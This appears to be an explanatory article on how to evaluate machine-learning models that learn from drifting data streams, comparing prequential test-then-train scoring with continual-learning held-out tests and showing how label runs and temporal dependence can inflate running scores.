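# Prequential and continual-learning evaluation of models that learn from data streams

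## Data streams, changing concepts and the two evaluation traditions

Prequential evaluation and continual-learning evaluation are two ways to measure the performance of a machine-learning model that keeps learning while in use, from data whose patterns change over time. Prequential evaluation scores the model on each new example just before the model trains on it, to measure how well the model copes with present conditions. Continual-learning evaluation tests saved copies of the model on held-out data (examples never used in training) from every set of conditions met so far, to measure how much the model has retained. The methods come from two research fields that have had little contact, although a fraud detector or traffic forecaster that learns in service may well need both.

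### A forecaster that goes out of date

CESNET3 connects universities, schools, dormitories and research institutes across the Czech Republic, and about half a million people use it daily. Operators of such networks forecast traffic to manage capacity and to catch attacks and faults, since a large gap between forecast and observed traffic can trigger an alarm. In *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) published 995 days of this traffic, from October 2023 to June 2026, and measured how quickly a forecaster's accuracy declines on it. They fitted a seasonal model once, on the first year, and scored it on consecutive 30-day blocks over the next 20 months. Its median error, on a percentage scale where 0 is a perfect forecast and 200 the worst possible, rose from 25.5% to 123.9%. A model of the same kind, refitted every 30 days on the most recent year, stayed near 29.5%. The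 test covered one class of model and 40 series with few gaps, so the speed of the decline may not carry over to other forecasters.

The usual way to assess a forecaster is to split the record at one date, fit the model on the data before it and report the average error on the data after it. If Koumar and colleagues had done only this, they would have reported a single average error for the frozen model, somewhere between 25.5% and 123.9%, and missed that the model performed adequately for its first two months. They therefore recommend reporting each year or sub-period separately. Using a shorter test period does not help much, because the result then holds for only one season.

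A fixed split also scores a single model, whereas the operator who refits every 30 days runs about twenty over those 20 months. The first model's score is weak evidence of how the others perform. Other forecasting models change even more often. The cellular-traffic model in *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) keeps training as new data arrive, with gentle updates in normal times and aggressive ones when a monitor detects that its errors have left their usual range.

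Updating a model can also erase what it learned earlier. A refit on the latest full year always includes one Christmas and one summer. If an operator instead updated the model every day on only the newest data, by June it might have lost what it had learned about December.

### Streams, concepts and drift

The traffic record is a data stream, which is an ordered, open-ended sequence of examples that a model receives over time. Each example pairs an input *X*, such as the traffic of the past few weeks, with a correct label *y*, such as the volume on the following day. A concept is the process that generates the inputs and their correct labels, and it stays fixed for a period. A teaching term on a university network is a rough example, because the same timetable and full buildings produce the traffic for some months.

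Formally, a concept is a joint probability distribution *P(X, y)*. It factors into *P(X)*, which describes how often each input occurs, and *P(y|X)*, the distribution of labels for a given input. Researchers who study data streams commonly assume, as in *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025), that the examples within one concept are independent draws from one distribution. Traffic data fits this assumption poorly, because conditions in one hour resemble those in the next. Researchers cannot observe a concept directly, only samples from it.

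Concept drift is a change of concept that calls for a change in the model. Its two main types differ in whether the correct labels of earlier inputs change. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates them with someone who is looking for an apartment and sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles. If the news site hires a new editor, the style of the articles changes, but articles about dwellings remain relevant. This is virtual drift, in which new kinds of input appear but the correct labels of earlier inputs stay the same. If the reader buys a home and starts looking for a holiday destination, articles about dwellings become irrelevant. This is real drift, because the same article now needs the opposite label. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives a medical example of real drift, in which the same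 symptoms point to a different illness after a new strain emerges.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Gama and colleagues call the new-editor example "population drift", and they list several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift". One involves a shift in the boundary between classes, while another excludes any effect on the concept to be learned. The definitions above follow Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. They base the distinction on inputs already seen, because what happens to those inputs determines whether old knowledge is still true. They therefore count even the arrival of entirely new classes as virtual drift, provided that no earlier example changes its label. They also describe a less obvious case, zoom-in virtual drift, in which new data concentrate in a region of inputs that used to be rare. The true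 rule has not changed, but the model had learned only a rough approximation of it in that region and now makes errors that rarely came up before.

A recurring concept is one that returns after others have replaced it. Traffic on CESNET3, for example, falls every Christmas and every summer, to a similar depth each year. Whether a model needs to change when a concept returns depends on the model. On one university's network, Koumar and colleagues found that a forecaster with two years of history and a term for the yearly cycle had a median scaled error of 0.87, against 1.39 for one with the same history but no such term. (On this scale, 1 is roughly the error of repeating past values.) A forecaster that can represent the yearly cycle can treat it as ordinary variation, so the cycle is drift only for a forecaster that cannot.

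Drifts also differ in speed:

- **Abrupt drift** replaces one concept with another at a single moment. In November 2023 a change to the way the campus Wi-Fi service eduroam used public addresses raised the number of active addresses on CESNET3, and the number never went back.
- **Gradual drift** is a period in which both concepts are active and the share of examples from the new one grows. The house-hunter who has begun to read about holiday homes still returns to dwellings for a while.
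- **Incremental drift** passes through many intermediate concepts, each close to the last, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Growth of about 5% a year in the traffic on CESNET3 is of this sort.

A learner may have trouble telling drift from one-off outliers. At the start of a gradual drift, the few examples from the new concept look much like random noise, as an early overview, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), noted. The learner therefore risks fitting noise if it reacts to every odd example and adapting late if it waits for certainty.

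### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is the ability to learn new things, and stability is the ability to keep what was learned. Learners generally gain one by losing some of the other. A neural network has this trade-off because it stores everything it has learned in one shared set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training on new examples moves the weights towards values that reduce the error on those examples, and usually away from the values that suited the old ones. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes the two extremes. With too much plasticity, the network loses old knowledge as it gains new knowledge. With too much stability, it suffers from what the paper calls entrenchment, where patterns learned early fix the weights so firmly that the network hardly learns later ones.

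A learner can prevent forgetting by storing every example and training on all of them each time, but its memory and computation then grow with the stream (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). The trade-off is therefore between learning from new data, retaining earlier knowledge and limiting resource use, so a fair comparison of two learners has to hold their resources equal.

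How much stability is desirable depends on the type of drift. A model should keep its old knowledge after virtual drift, because that knowledge is still correct. Real drift makes the old rule give wrong answers, so a model that keeps applying it does worse. Recurring concepts complicate this second case because the old rule may become correct again, for example when a season returns.

### Two communities and their tests

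Streaming machine learning developed around what Cossu and colleagues call natural streams, which sensors, payment systems and networks produce in real time. Gama and colleagues require a learner to finish with each example before the next one arrives, using a fixed amount of memory. It typically processes each example once and must be ready to predict at any moment. Under these limits it cannot keep its history, and researchers do not expect it to. The aim is to perform well on the current concept and recover quickly after a drift. If an old concept returns, the learner learns it again from scratch. Much of the research therefore concerns drift detectors, which monitor for signs of change, such as a rising error rate, and then prompt the model to adapt.

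The usual way to evaluate a model on a data stream is prequential evaluation, which uses each example first to test the model and then to train it. This suits natural streams because the correct label often arrives soon after the prediction. For example, Monday's forecast of Tuesday's traffic can be checked on Tuesday. The evaluator doesn't need to hold out a test set, and the score reflects the model's performance on the current concept. The next section gives the formulas.

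Continual learning grew out of the discovery that neural networks can forget what they have learned when they are trained on something new. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had supposed that new training would do only mild damage to a network's existing knowledge, because the many small changes to its weights would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989, in an experiment that French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network thoroughly on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9), then on the sums that involve adding two. The network rapidly lost the first set. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but relatively gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network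 can learn both sets if the training interleaves them, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

To study the problem under controlled conditions, researchers split existing datasets into pieces. A standard example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The network trains on all the zeros and ones, then on the twos and threes, and so on up to the eights and nines. Each pair is a task, a segment of the stream that the evaluator treats as one concept. Without protection against forgetting, the network's accuracy on earlier pairs drops almost to zero, because it labels every image as one of the two most recent digits. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, observed that most work on learning new classes in sequence used split versions of MNIST and a few other well-known image collections.

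Cossu and colleagues call streams of this type artificial, because the data exist in full beforehand and only the order of presentation makes them a stream. The drift in them is almost always virtual, since an image of a three keeps that label whatever comes after it. Old tests therefore remain fair, and it is natural to go back and test the network on earlier tasks. The original dataset's test set splits along the same lines as the training data, which gives every task a held-out test. And since the goal is to recognise all ten digits, a network that can recognise only eights and nines has failed. Continual-learning evaluation follows from these conditions, and a later section describes its table of scores, the accuracy matrix.

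Neither test transfers easily to the other community's data. Giannini, Ziffer and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments*, consider prequential evaluation a robust way to assess adaptation but an insufficient one, because it does not measure forgetting. In the traffic case, a forecaster could lose everything it knew about Christmas by June without any change in its June score. Held-out tests, by contrast, can penalise adaptation. A forecaster that had adapted properly to the eduroam change could do badly on traffic from before November 2023, and the drop in its score would count as forgetting. Natural streams also do not come divided into tasks. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) used the first 40 weeks of the same Czech traffic and had to choose the boundaries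 themselves. A later section discusses how much their results depended on that choice.

Online continual learning shares features with both fields. As in streaming, the data arrive a few examples at a time, and the model normally gets a single pass over them. As in continual learning, the model is usually a deep neural network, and researchers test it on held-out data from earlier tasks. In the lecture slides *Learning from Data Streams versus (Online) Continual Learning*, Pfahringer distinguishes stream learning, which aims to adjust only to the current concept, from online continual learning, which must also preserve knowledge of previous ones. Cossu and colleagues find that the online continual learning literature still focuses mainly on forgetting and most often studies virtual drift, largely leaving out real drift.

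### Three learners that recur

Experiments in both traditions tend to compare a small set of learners. Naive fine-tuning trains a network on each new example with no measure against forgetting, and serves as a baseline for how readily an unprotected network learns and forgets. Experience replay stores a limited number of past examples and mixes some of them into each round of training on new ones. Adaptive random forest, from the streaming tradition, is an ensemble of decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple tests on the input. Its built-in drift detectors let it adapt without any outside signal that the concept has changed. Khan and Sadaoui nonetheless class it as "passive", their term for methods that update continuously without detecting drift.

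## How prequential evaluation scores a learner on the data arriving now

The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". The approach goes back to *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), an essay written for the 150th anniversary of the Royal Statistical Society. Its central idea, as summarized in *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999), is to judge a method of statistical inference by using it to forecast each observation from the ones before it and seeing how well the forecasts turned out. The forecasts can come from any source. In his lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid allows a full probability model, a rule that always follows whichever model has done best so far, or a weather forecaster with no explicit system. The approach therefore suits stream learners, whose internal state changes with every example.

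### The test-then-train loop

Applied to a learner on a data stream, the method is a loop:

1. The learner receives the input of the next example.
2. It predicts the label.
3. The correct label arrives.
4. The evaluator compares prediction and label and records a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one.
5. The learner trains on the example, and the loop starts again.

The learner must be scored on new data before it trains on that data, a condition Dawid calls "no peeping". Otherwise, a learner that merely memorised examples could get a perfect score. Prequential evaluation differs from cross-validation, the usual way to reuse scarce data, because it uses only earlier data to predict later data. Cross-validation uses each part of the dataset as the test set in turn, so Tuesday's data may help to predict Monday's.

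The loss on the hundredth example comes from a model trained on the previous 99, and the loss on the thousandth from a model trained on the previous 999. A prequential score averages the losses of these many successive models, so it measures the learning procedure over the course of training.

Researchers often run the loop in small batches. In *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each learner predicts 100 rows at a time and receives their labels one batch later. If some labels never arrive, the evaluator can compute the loss only on the labeled rows. The next section covers the problems that longer label delays cause. Researchers in online continual learning call the running prequential accuracy "online accuracy". For classification, it is one minus the running error.

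### Three ways to average the errors

The loop produces a growing list of losses, which the evaluator has to reduce to one number. *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) describes three ways to do this. Here, *e(k)* is the loss on example *k*.

The cumulative error averages every loss since the start of the stream:

*E(i)* = [*e(1)* + *e(2)* + … + *e(i)*] / *i*

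The sliding-window error averages only the last *w* losses:

*W(i)* = [*e(i−w+1)* + … + *e(i)*] / *w*

The fading-factor error keeps all the losses but multiplies the weight of each by a constant α, slightly below 1, every time a new example arrives. The evaluator updates two running sums, both starting from zero, and divides one by the other:

*S(i)* = *e(i)* + α·*S(i−1)*  *N(i)* = 1 + α·*N(i−1)*  *F(i)* = *S(i)* / *N(i)*

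Suppose a learner gets its first two examples wrong and the next two right, so the losses are 1, 1, 0, 0. The cumulative error is 2/4 = 0.50, and the error over a window of the last two examples is 0. With α = 0.9, *S* is 1, 1.9, 1.71 and 1.539 after each example, and *N* is 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.439. The fading error is 1.539/3.439, or about 0.45. It is below 0.50 because the two mistakes are older and have weights of 0.729 and 0.81, while the two correct predictions have weights of 0.9 and 1.

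Cumulative error and error over a recent window differ widely when a concept changes after a long stable period. Suppose a learner makes 5% errors over 10,000 examples, and then an abrupt drift raises its error rate to 50%. If the learner doesn't adapt, its expected total after 500 more examples is 500 + 250 = 750 errors in 10,500 predictions, a cumulative error of about 7%. The last 1,000 examples include about 25 errors from before the drift and 250 from after it, an error of about 27.5%.

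| Examples since the drift | Cumulative error | Error over the last 1,000 | Fading error, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 27.5% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |

After the drift, the windowed error reaches 27.5% in 500 examples, but the cumulative error would need 10,000. An operator watching only the cumulative error might well think the learner had become slightly less accurate when it had become useless.

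A window also delays the estimate, both when the error rises and when it recovers. If the learner in this example returned to 5% errors after 500 bad predictions, the windowed error would stay at 27.5% for another 500 examples, because all the bad predictions would still be inside the window. It would return to 5% only 1,500 examples after the drift. A shorter window reacts sooner but gives a noisier estimate. If errors are independent, a window of 1,000 examples puts the estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true error rate 95% of the time, even in the worst case, and a window of 10,000 puts it within 1 point. The larger window takes ten times as long to drop the old concept.

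The fading factor α involves the same choice. As the stream goes on, *N* approaches 1/(1−α), so α = 0.999 gives past examples a total weight of about 1,000, most of it on recent ones. The main practical advantage of fading is that it uses less memory. A window has to store its last *w* losses so that it can drop the oldest, while the fading error needs only *S* and *N*.

Experimenters who built the stream know where the drifts are and can restart the average at each one. Cossu and colleagues use a window of 1,000 examples and empty it at every drift, so that predictions on the old and new concepts do not mix. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026), which tests neural networks on streams with dependence over time, likewise computes the score from the first example after the latest drift. In the example above, the restarted average would be about 50% after 500 examples, which is the learner's real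 error rate on the new concept. However, the first few readings after each restart are very noisy, and on a natural stream nobody knows exactly when a drift occurs.

Published scores are hard to compare unless papers report their evaluation choices. In *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) collected the accuracy that five papers reported for the same algorithm, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. On a forest cover dataset, the figures ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%. They attributed such gaps to differing evaluation strategies and unspecified behaviour.

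### What the convergence theorems prove

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues proved that the cumulative, windowed and fading errors all approach the Bayes error in the long run if the data are stationary and the learner is consistent. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a concept. Data are stationary when the examples are independent draws from one concept that never changes. A learner is consistent if, given enough such examples, it comes as close as one likes to the Bayes error with high probability. The Bayes error is above zero when the same input can carry different labels. It is 26% in one standard artificial stream, where the learner has to read a digit from a faulty display.

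Under these conditions the cumulative error converges to the Bayes error, as does the error on a large held-out test set. The windowed error also does so if the window is large enough, and the fading error does so approximately. The cumulative error converges because only finitely many losses occur before the learner becomes nearly as good as it can be, so their share of the average shrinks towards zero as the stream grows. The later losses average out to the Bayes error by the law of large numbers.

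Early losses take a long time to wash out, however, and this makes the cumulative error pessimistic. It is a weighted mean of two parts:

*E(i)* = [(*i−w*)/*i*] × (average of the older losses) + (*w/i*) × *W(i)*

On stationary data a consistent learner improves with training, so its older losses are on average higher than its recent ones, and *E(i)* is at least as large as *W(i)*. A learner with 30% errors on its first 1,000 examples and 10% on the next 9,000 has a cumulative error of 12%, although the model now in use errs 10% of the time. This gap is a bias if the goal is to measure the current model, but 12% is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how often the system has been wrong since it went live.

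The theorems do not cover drift, and without stationarity the inequality can reverse. In the earlier example, the cumulative error was only 7% even though the learner had begun to get half its predictions wrong. To study drifting data, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues simulated one abrupt drift in each of four artificial streams and ran two variants of a decision-tree learner on each. They monitored the running error with the standard Page-Hinkley test, which raises an alarm when values rise persistently above their past average. With the cumulative error as input, the test missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, detection took 19,698 examples on average, compared with 1,069 with a window of 1,000 and 836 with a fading factor of 0.997. Longer windows and larger fading factors delayed detection, and in one combination they caused a few missed alarms. Because all the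 simulated drifts were abrupt, the experiments give less guidance about slow change.

### Periodic holdout tests

The main alternative within stream learning is the periodic holdout test. The evaluator sets aside a batch of labelled examples and pauses at regular intervals to test the current model on all of them. Each result is an estimate of a single model's error, and it is unbiased if the batch is large enough. This avoids the pessimism of the cumulative average.

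On a drifting stream, the test batch has to change as well. Haug and colleagues say that it should represent the active concept, so the evaluator keeps replacing old examples with new ones, whereas continual-learning evaluation would keep the old ones. Just after an unexpected drift, the batch still consists of examples from the previous concept, and a learner that has adapted quickly may score worse than one that has not. The evaluator can also miss short concepts. If it tests every 10,000 examples, a concept that lasts for 3,000 can begin and end between two tests. Haug and colleagues recommend periodic holdout only when both the data and the model are known to be stable, and prequential evaluation otherwise.

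### Unbalanced classes and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 card transactions are fraudulent. A detector that labels every transaction legitimate is useless, but its accuracy is 90%. A detector that flags 100 transactions, 60 of them fraudulent, has an accuracy of 92%, only two points higher.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the accuracy exceeds what chance agreement would give:

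κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the learner's accuracy and *c* is the expected accuracy of a guesser that assigns labels at random, using each label as often as the learner does. The detector that flags 100 transactions has *c* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.56. For the detector that never flags anything, *c* equals *p*, so κ is 0. κ is 1 when every prediction is correct and negative when the learner does worse than the random guesser. Cossu and colleagues treat values between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial agreement and higher values as nearly perfect.

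The correction matters more on a stream than on a fixed dataset because the balance of classes can change. If fraud fell from 10% of transactions to 1%, the accuracy of the worthless detector would rise from 90% to 99% without any learning, while its kappa would stay at 0. An evaluator can compute kappa over a sliding window like any other score, but it is undefined in a window where all the labels and predictions belong to the same class, since *c* is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Haug and colleagues also accept the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the learner flags.

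### Comparing two learners

Two learners on the same stream face the same examples in the same order, so an evaluator can compare them one prediction at a time. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues use the McNemar test, which counts only the examples that exactly one learner gets wrong. If learner A alone errs on *a* examples and learner B alone errs on *b*, the statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*). With 30 errors by A alone and 10 by B alone, it is 400/40 = 10, which is above 6.635, the threshold for significance at the 99% level. For losses other than right or wrong, they use the logarithm of the ratio of A's accumulated loss to B's, which is negative whenever A's loss is lower.

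Both statistics share the weakness of the cumulative error when computed over the whole stream. In an experiment with an artificial drifting stream, the McNemar statistic for two simple classifiers, one of which relearned after each detected drift, crossed the threshold once and stayed past it. Windows and fading factors made it follow the current difference, but whether that difference was significant then depended on the fading factor. Checking a statistic after every example also makes it more likely to cross a fixed threshold by chance than testing it once. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (2025) uses sequential statistical methods, which allow for data that keep arriving, to choose between two forecasting methods. Haug and colleagues describe a more compute-intensive option, which runs several copies of each learner in parallel and, for each example,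 draws one copy at random to test while the others train on it. This produces the repeated measurements that ordinary significance tests need.

### Concepts that are not arriving

Prequential evaluation cannot distinguish two traffic forecasters that make the same predictions in June, even if only one has kept what it learned about Christmas. Their losses are identical, and so are their cumulative, windowed and fading errors, for any window length or fading factor. Kappa, F1 and the McNemar statistic do not reveal the difference either, because they depend only on the predictions and labels. Good scores from December do not show what either model still remembers in June, because they measure the models as they were in December.

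This limit follows from the weak prequential principle, on which Dawid built the method. Dawid and Vovk state that an assessment must depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, "and not further on the strategies (if any) which might have produced these". They show that forecasters with different models can issue identical forecasts for one sequence of outcomes, and under the principle these forecasters must receive the same assessment. The principle makes sense for a weather forecaster who has no explicit strategy to inspect. But whether a learner still knows an earlier concept depends on what it would predict on data that are not arriving, and the principle deliberately excludes such predictions. Finding out requires a test outside the stream, such as the held-out tests used in continual-learning evaluation.

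Prequential error reflects forgetting only in proportion to how often old inputs still arrive. If 1% of current examples resemble an earlier concept and the learner has completely forgotten it, its running error rises by at most one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish reliably from noise in a window of 1,000 examples.

A recurring concept exposes the difference, because the old inputs or the old rule return and the forgetful learner makes mistakes on them. A concept may take a long time to recur, though. The 995 days of Czech network traffic contain three Christmases, and therefore only two returns. When a concept does return, the resulting dip in the score has several possible causes.

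Wu and colleagues measured such dips with a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that predicts the label of a table row from a set of labelled example rows. Its weights stay fixed, so it adapts only when the examples change. On three artificial streams with returning concepts, they compared three ways to choose the examples. In the five batches after a concept came back, the model's accuracy was only 0.17 to 0.51 with a window of the most recent rows, but at least 0.99 with the concept's own old rows. A third policy, which emptied the window whenever a drift detector fired, reached 0.81 to 0.88 even though it had no old rows from the returning concept. Most of the dip therefore came from leftover examples of the concept that had just ended, whose rule contradicted the returning one, rather than from the lack of old rows. The contradictory examples also explain how accuracy could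 fall to 0.17 on problems with two classes, where guessing gives about 0.5.

When an old concept returns, a learner's prequential score can dip because the learner is slow to detect the change, even if it has forgotten nothing. If the inputs look the same under both concepts and only the correct labels differ, no learner can tell that the old concept is back until the first labels arrive. It must then recognise which concept has returned, and it can choose the wrong model even if it has kept a perfect one for that concept. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) treats this recognition as a separate step, in which the system compares a stored representation of each past concept with the newest part of the stream.

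The dip also depends on how quickly the model relearns, which varies greatly between concepts. Wu and colleagues built concepts of graded difficulty and found that the model needed about 50 rows to learn the easiest and more than 1,000 to learn the hardest. Concepts from the usual artificial stream generators took about 200 rows. On 30 streams from those generators, where each concept lasted for 2,000 rows, a learner that emptied its window at each detected drift averaged 94.8% accuracy, against 95.0% for a system that stored old concepts and recalled them. A learner that discards old concepts can therefore score almost as well as one that stores them, even when concepts recur often, if it relearns quickly.

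*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) separates these effects in theory by dividing the accuracy after a drift into a mismatch phase, when the outdated model is still in use, an adaptation phase, when the learner trains on the new concept, and a stable phase. Suppose that a concept returns for 1,000 examples. One learner has kept its old model but takes 200 examples to notice the return. Its accuracy is 20% until then and 95% afterward, so its average is 80%. Another learner has forgotten the concept entirely. It notices the change after 50 examples at 20% accuracy, relearns the concept over the next 300 at an average of 57.5%, and then predicts with 95% accuracy, so its average is also 80%. A plot of the windowed error might reveal the difference, but the average over the returning concept does not show which learner had forgotten it.

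Measures designed for the period after a drift have the same ambiguity. Haug and colleagues define deterioration as the mean loss in a window after the drift minus the mean loss in a window before it, and restoration time as the number of steps until the loss returns to its earlier average. Both require knowing when the drift occurred, and the loss may never return to that average if the new concept is harder than the old one. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, warns that the properties of the data influence these recovery measures, as they do accuracy. The evidence includes an earlier experiment in which rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals, without drift detection, gave better accuracy than every detector tested. Good accuracy after an old concept returns is therefore weak evidence that the learner detected the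 change, and even weaker evidence that it remembered the concept.

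## What can inflate or distort the running score

Prequential evaluation assumes that each new example is a fresh test, that the learner finishes training before the next example arrives, and that the correct label follows immediately. Real streams often break these assumptions, and the running score then depends on more than how well the learner has adapted.

### Neighbouring examples that share a label

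In many streams, consecutive examples share a label more often than chance would produce, because the conditions behind the labels last longer than the interval between examples. An electricity price that is above its daily average at noon is usually still above it at half past twelve. This is called temporal dependence, which means that knowing one example changes the probabilities for another. According to *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), it can occur even while the concept stays fixed. In one of the artificial generators in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a point moves around a square in a random walk, and a boundary determines its label. The rule stays the same throughout a concept, but labels come in runs because the point can take many steps to cross the boundary.

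A predictor can exploit such runs without looking at the input. The simplest way is to repeat the last label, a method called the persistent or no-change classifier. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, proposed it as a baseline. Its accuracy is the probability that two consecutive labels match:

*p*<sub>per</sub> = Σ *P(i)* · *P(i|i)*

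Here *P(i)* is the share of class *i* in the stream, and *P(i|i)* is the probability that class *i* follows itself. Without temporal dependence, *P(i|i)* equals *P(i)*, so the sum becomes Σ *P(i)*².

Their main example was the Electricity dataset, 45,312 half-hourly records from the Australian state of New South Wales between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down relative to its average over the previous 24 hours. The larger class makes up 58% of the labels, so the no-change classifier would be right about 51% of the time if the labels were independent, but it reached 85.3%. Žliobaitė and colleagues collected 18 published accuracies of adaptive learners on this dataset, and only six were higher, one of them measured on a subset.

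In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), the no-change classifier beat a simple learner with a drift detector on Electricity and on two other standard benchmarks, forest cover types and poker hands. The forest data is ordered geographically, so consecutive examples come from neighbouring places. The no-change classifier scores 43% on the original poker data, as expected for independent labels, but 75% on the version that comes with MOA, a widely used stream-learning toolkit. Most of the apparent predictability therefore comes from the reordering of the file.

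Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for unbalanced classes, does not expose the problem. On Electricity, the no-change classifier has a kappa of (0.853 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513), or about 0.70, which by the usual reading is substantial agreement. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore defined a second statistic, Kappa-Temporal, which replaces the random guesser with the no-change classifier:

κ<sub>per</sub> = (*p* − *p*<sub>per</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>per</sub>)

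A learner that does no better than repeating the last label has a Kappa-Temporal (κ<sub>per</sub>) of 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. The learner with a drift detector reached 81.2% on Electricity, so its κ<sub>per</sub> is about −0.28. But Kappa-Temporal can overrate a classifier when the classes are imbalanced. In a dataset of daily ozone readings, 97% of days belong to one class, and repeating the last label is right on 95% of days. A classifier that always predicts the common class therefore gets a κ<sub>per</sub> of 0.4, while its ordinary kappa is 0. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend the geometric mean of the two, with negative values set to 0, so that a learner scores above 0 only if it beats both baselines.

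Temporal dependence can also make a bad drift detector look good. A detector normally discards the old model when it raises an alarm. Žliobaitė and colleagues replaced a working detector with one that raised alarms at random, and accuracy on Electricity and the forest data rose as the false alarms became more frequent. Accuracy still rose after they shuffled examples within each class, which removed the drift but kept the order of the labels. When they shuffled the whole dataset, false alarms lowered accuracy. A model that has just restarted has seen only a few recent examples, often all with the same label, so it tends to repeat that label.

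Runs of errors also make the score noisier. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, found that the variance of a fading error with α = 0.98 on Electricity was nine times what independent errors would give. The estimate should have been as precise as a plain average of 99 independent losses, but it was only as precise as an average of about 11, so the usual margin of error would have to be three times as wide. On a dataset of airline delays, the correction was only about 4%. Part of the Electricity figure may come from real drift, which the calculation did not separate from dependence between errors.

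Recall, the share of a class's examples that the learner finds, can also be distorted when the class is rare. If a window contains no examples of the class, recall is zero divided by zero, and software that records this as 0 plots a drop that never happened. If a class makes up 8% of a stream and its examples arrive independently, fewer than 1% of 60-example windows contain none of them. In a simulation where they arrived in bursts, 58% of windows contained none.

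### A classifier that never sees the image

The same problem affects online continual learning, where deep networks learn from streams of photographs. Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced the best-known stream, CLOC, in 2021. It contains 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014 in chronological order, and the task is to name which of 712 regions each photo comes from. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) notes that the drift in CLOC is gradual. A network trained in the ordinary way, on shuffled data, gets only 10% to 20% of held-out photos right.

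People upload photos in albums, and an album tends to come from one place. To allow for this, Cai and colleagues scored only the images from the first new album in each batch, according to *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022). *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that later work has mostly dropped this filter and scored every next image. Online accuracies on CLOC from the two protocols are therefore not comparable.

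Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested how much the unfiltered score depends on repeated labels. They used CLOC and CGLM, a stream of landmark photos in upload order with 10,788 classes. Their "blind classifier" receives no images and predicts the most common label among the last *K* examples, with *K* tuned on separate data. On CGLM the best *K* was 1, which makes it the no-change classifier, and it reached 50% online accuracy, against 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC the best *K* was 10, and it reached 17%, against 2%.

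They then checked whether a deep network could learn the same shortcut. Their model, OverAdapt, freezes all but the last layer of a pretrained image network and trains that layer on the most recent examples. They measured retention by testing the final model on held-out images from the whole stream. They call this backward transfer, but it is plain accuracy. They also tried training the whole network and replacing the recent examples with a random selection from everything seen so far.

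| Training | Online accuracy, CGLM | Online accuracy, CLOC | Retention, CGLM | Retention, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt: recent examples, last layer only | 82% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Recent examples, whole network | 78% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Random past examples, whole network | 34% | 14% | 42% | 18% |

OverAdapt beat the best published method tested on CGLM by more than 30 points, although it retained almost nothing from earlier in the stream. The choice of recent examples made most of the difference. OverAdapt's network had been pretrained on a larger image collection than its rivals' networks, but this does not explain the result, since training all of a more ordinary network on recent examples gave 78%.

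Kappa-Temporal would not have revealed that OverAdapt exploits runs of identical labels, because it exposes only learners that do worse than the no-change classifier. That classifier is 50% accurate on CGLM, which gives OverAdapt a κ<sub>per</sub> of 0.64 and the model trained on random past examples a κ<sub>per</sub> of −0.32. OverAdapt beats the no-change classifier because it combines the runs of labels with some information from the images.

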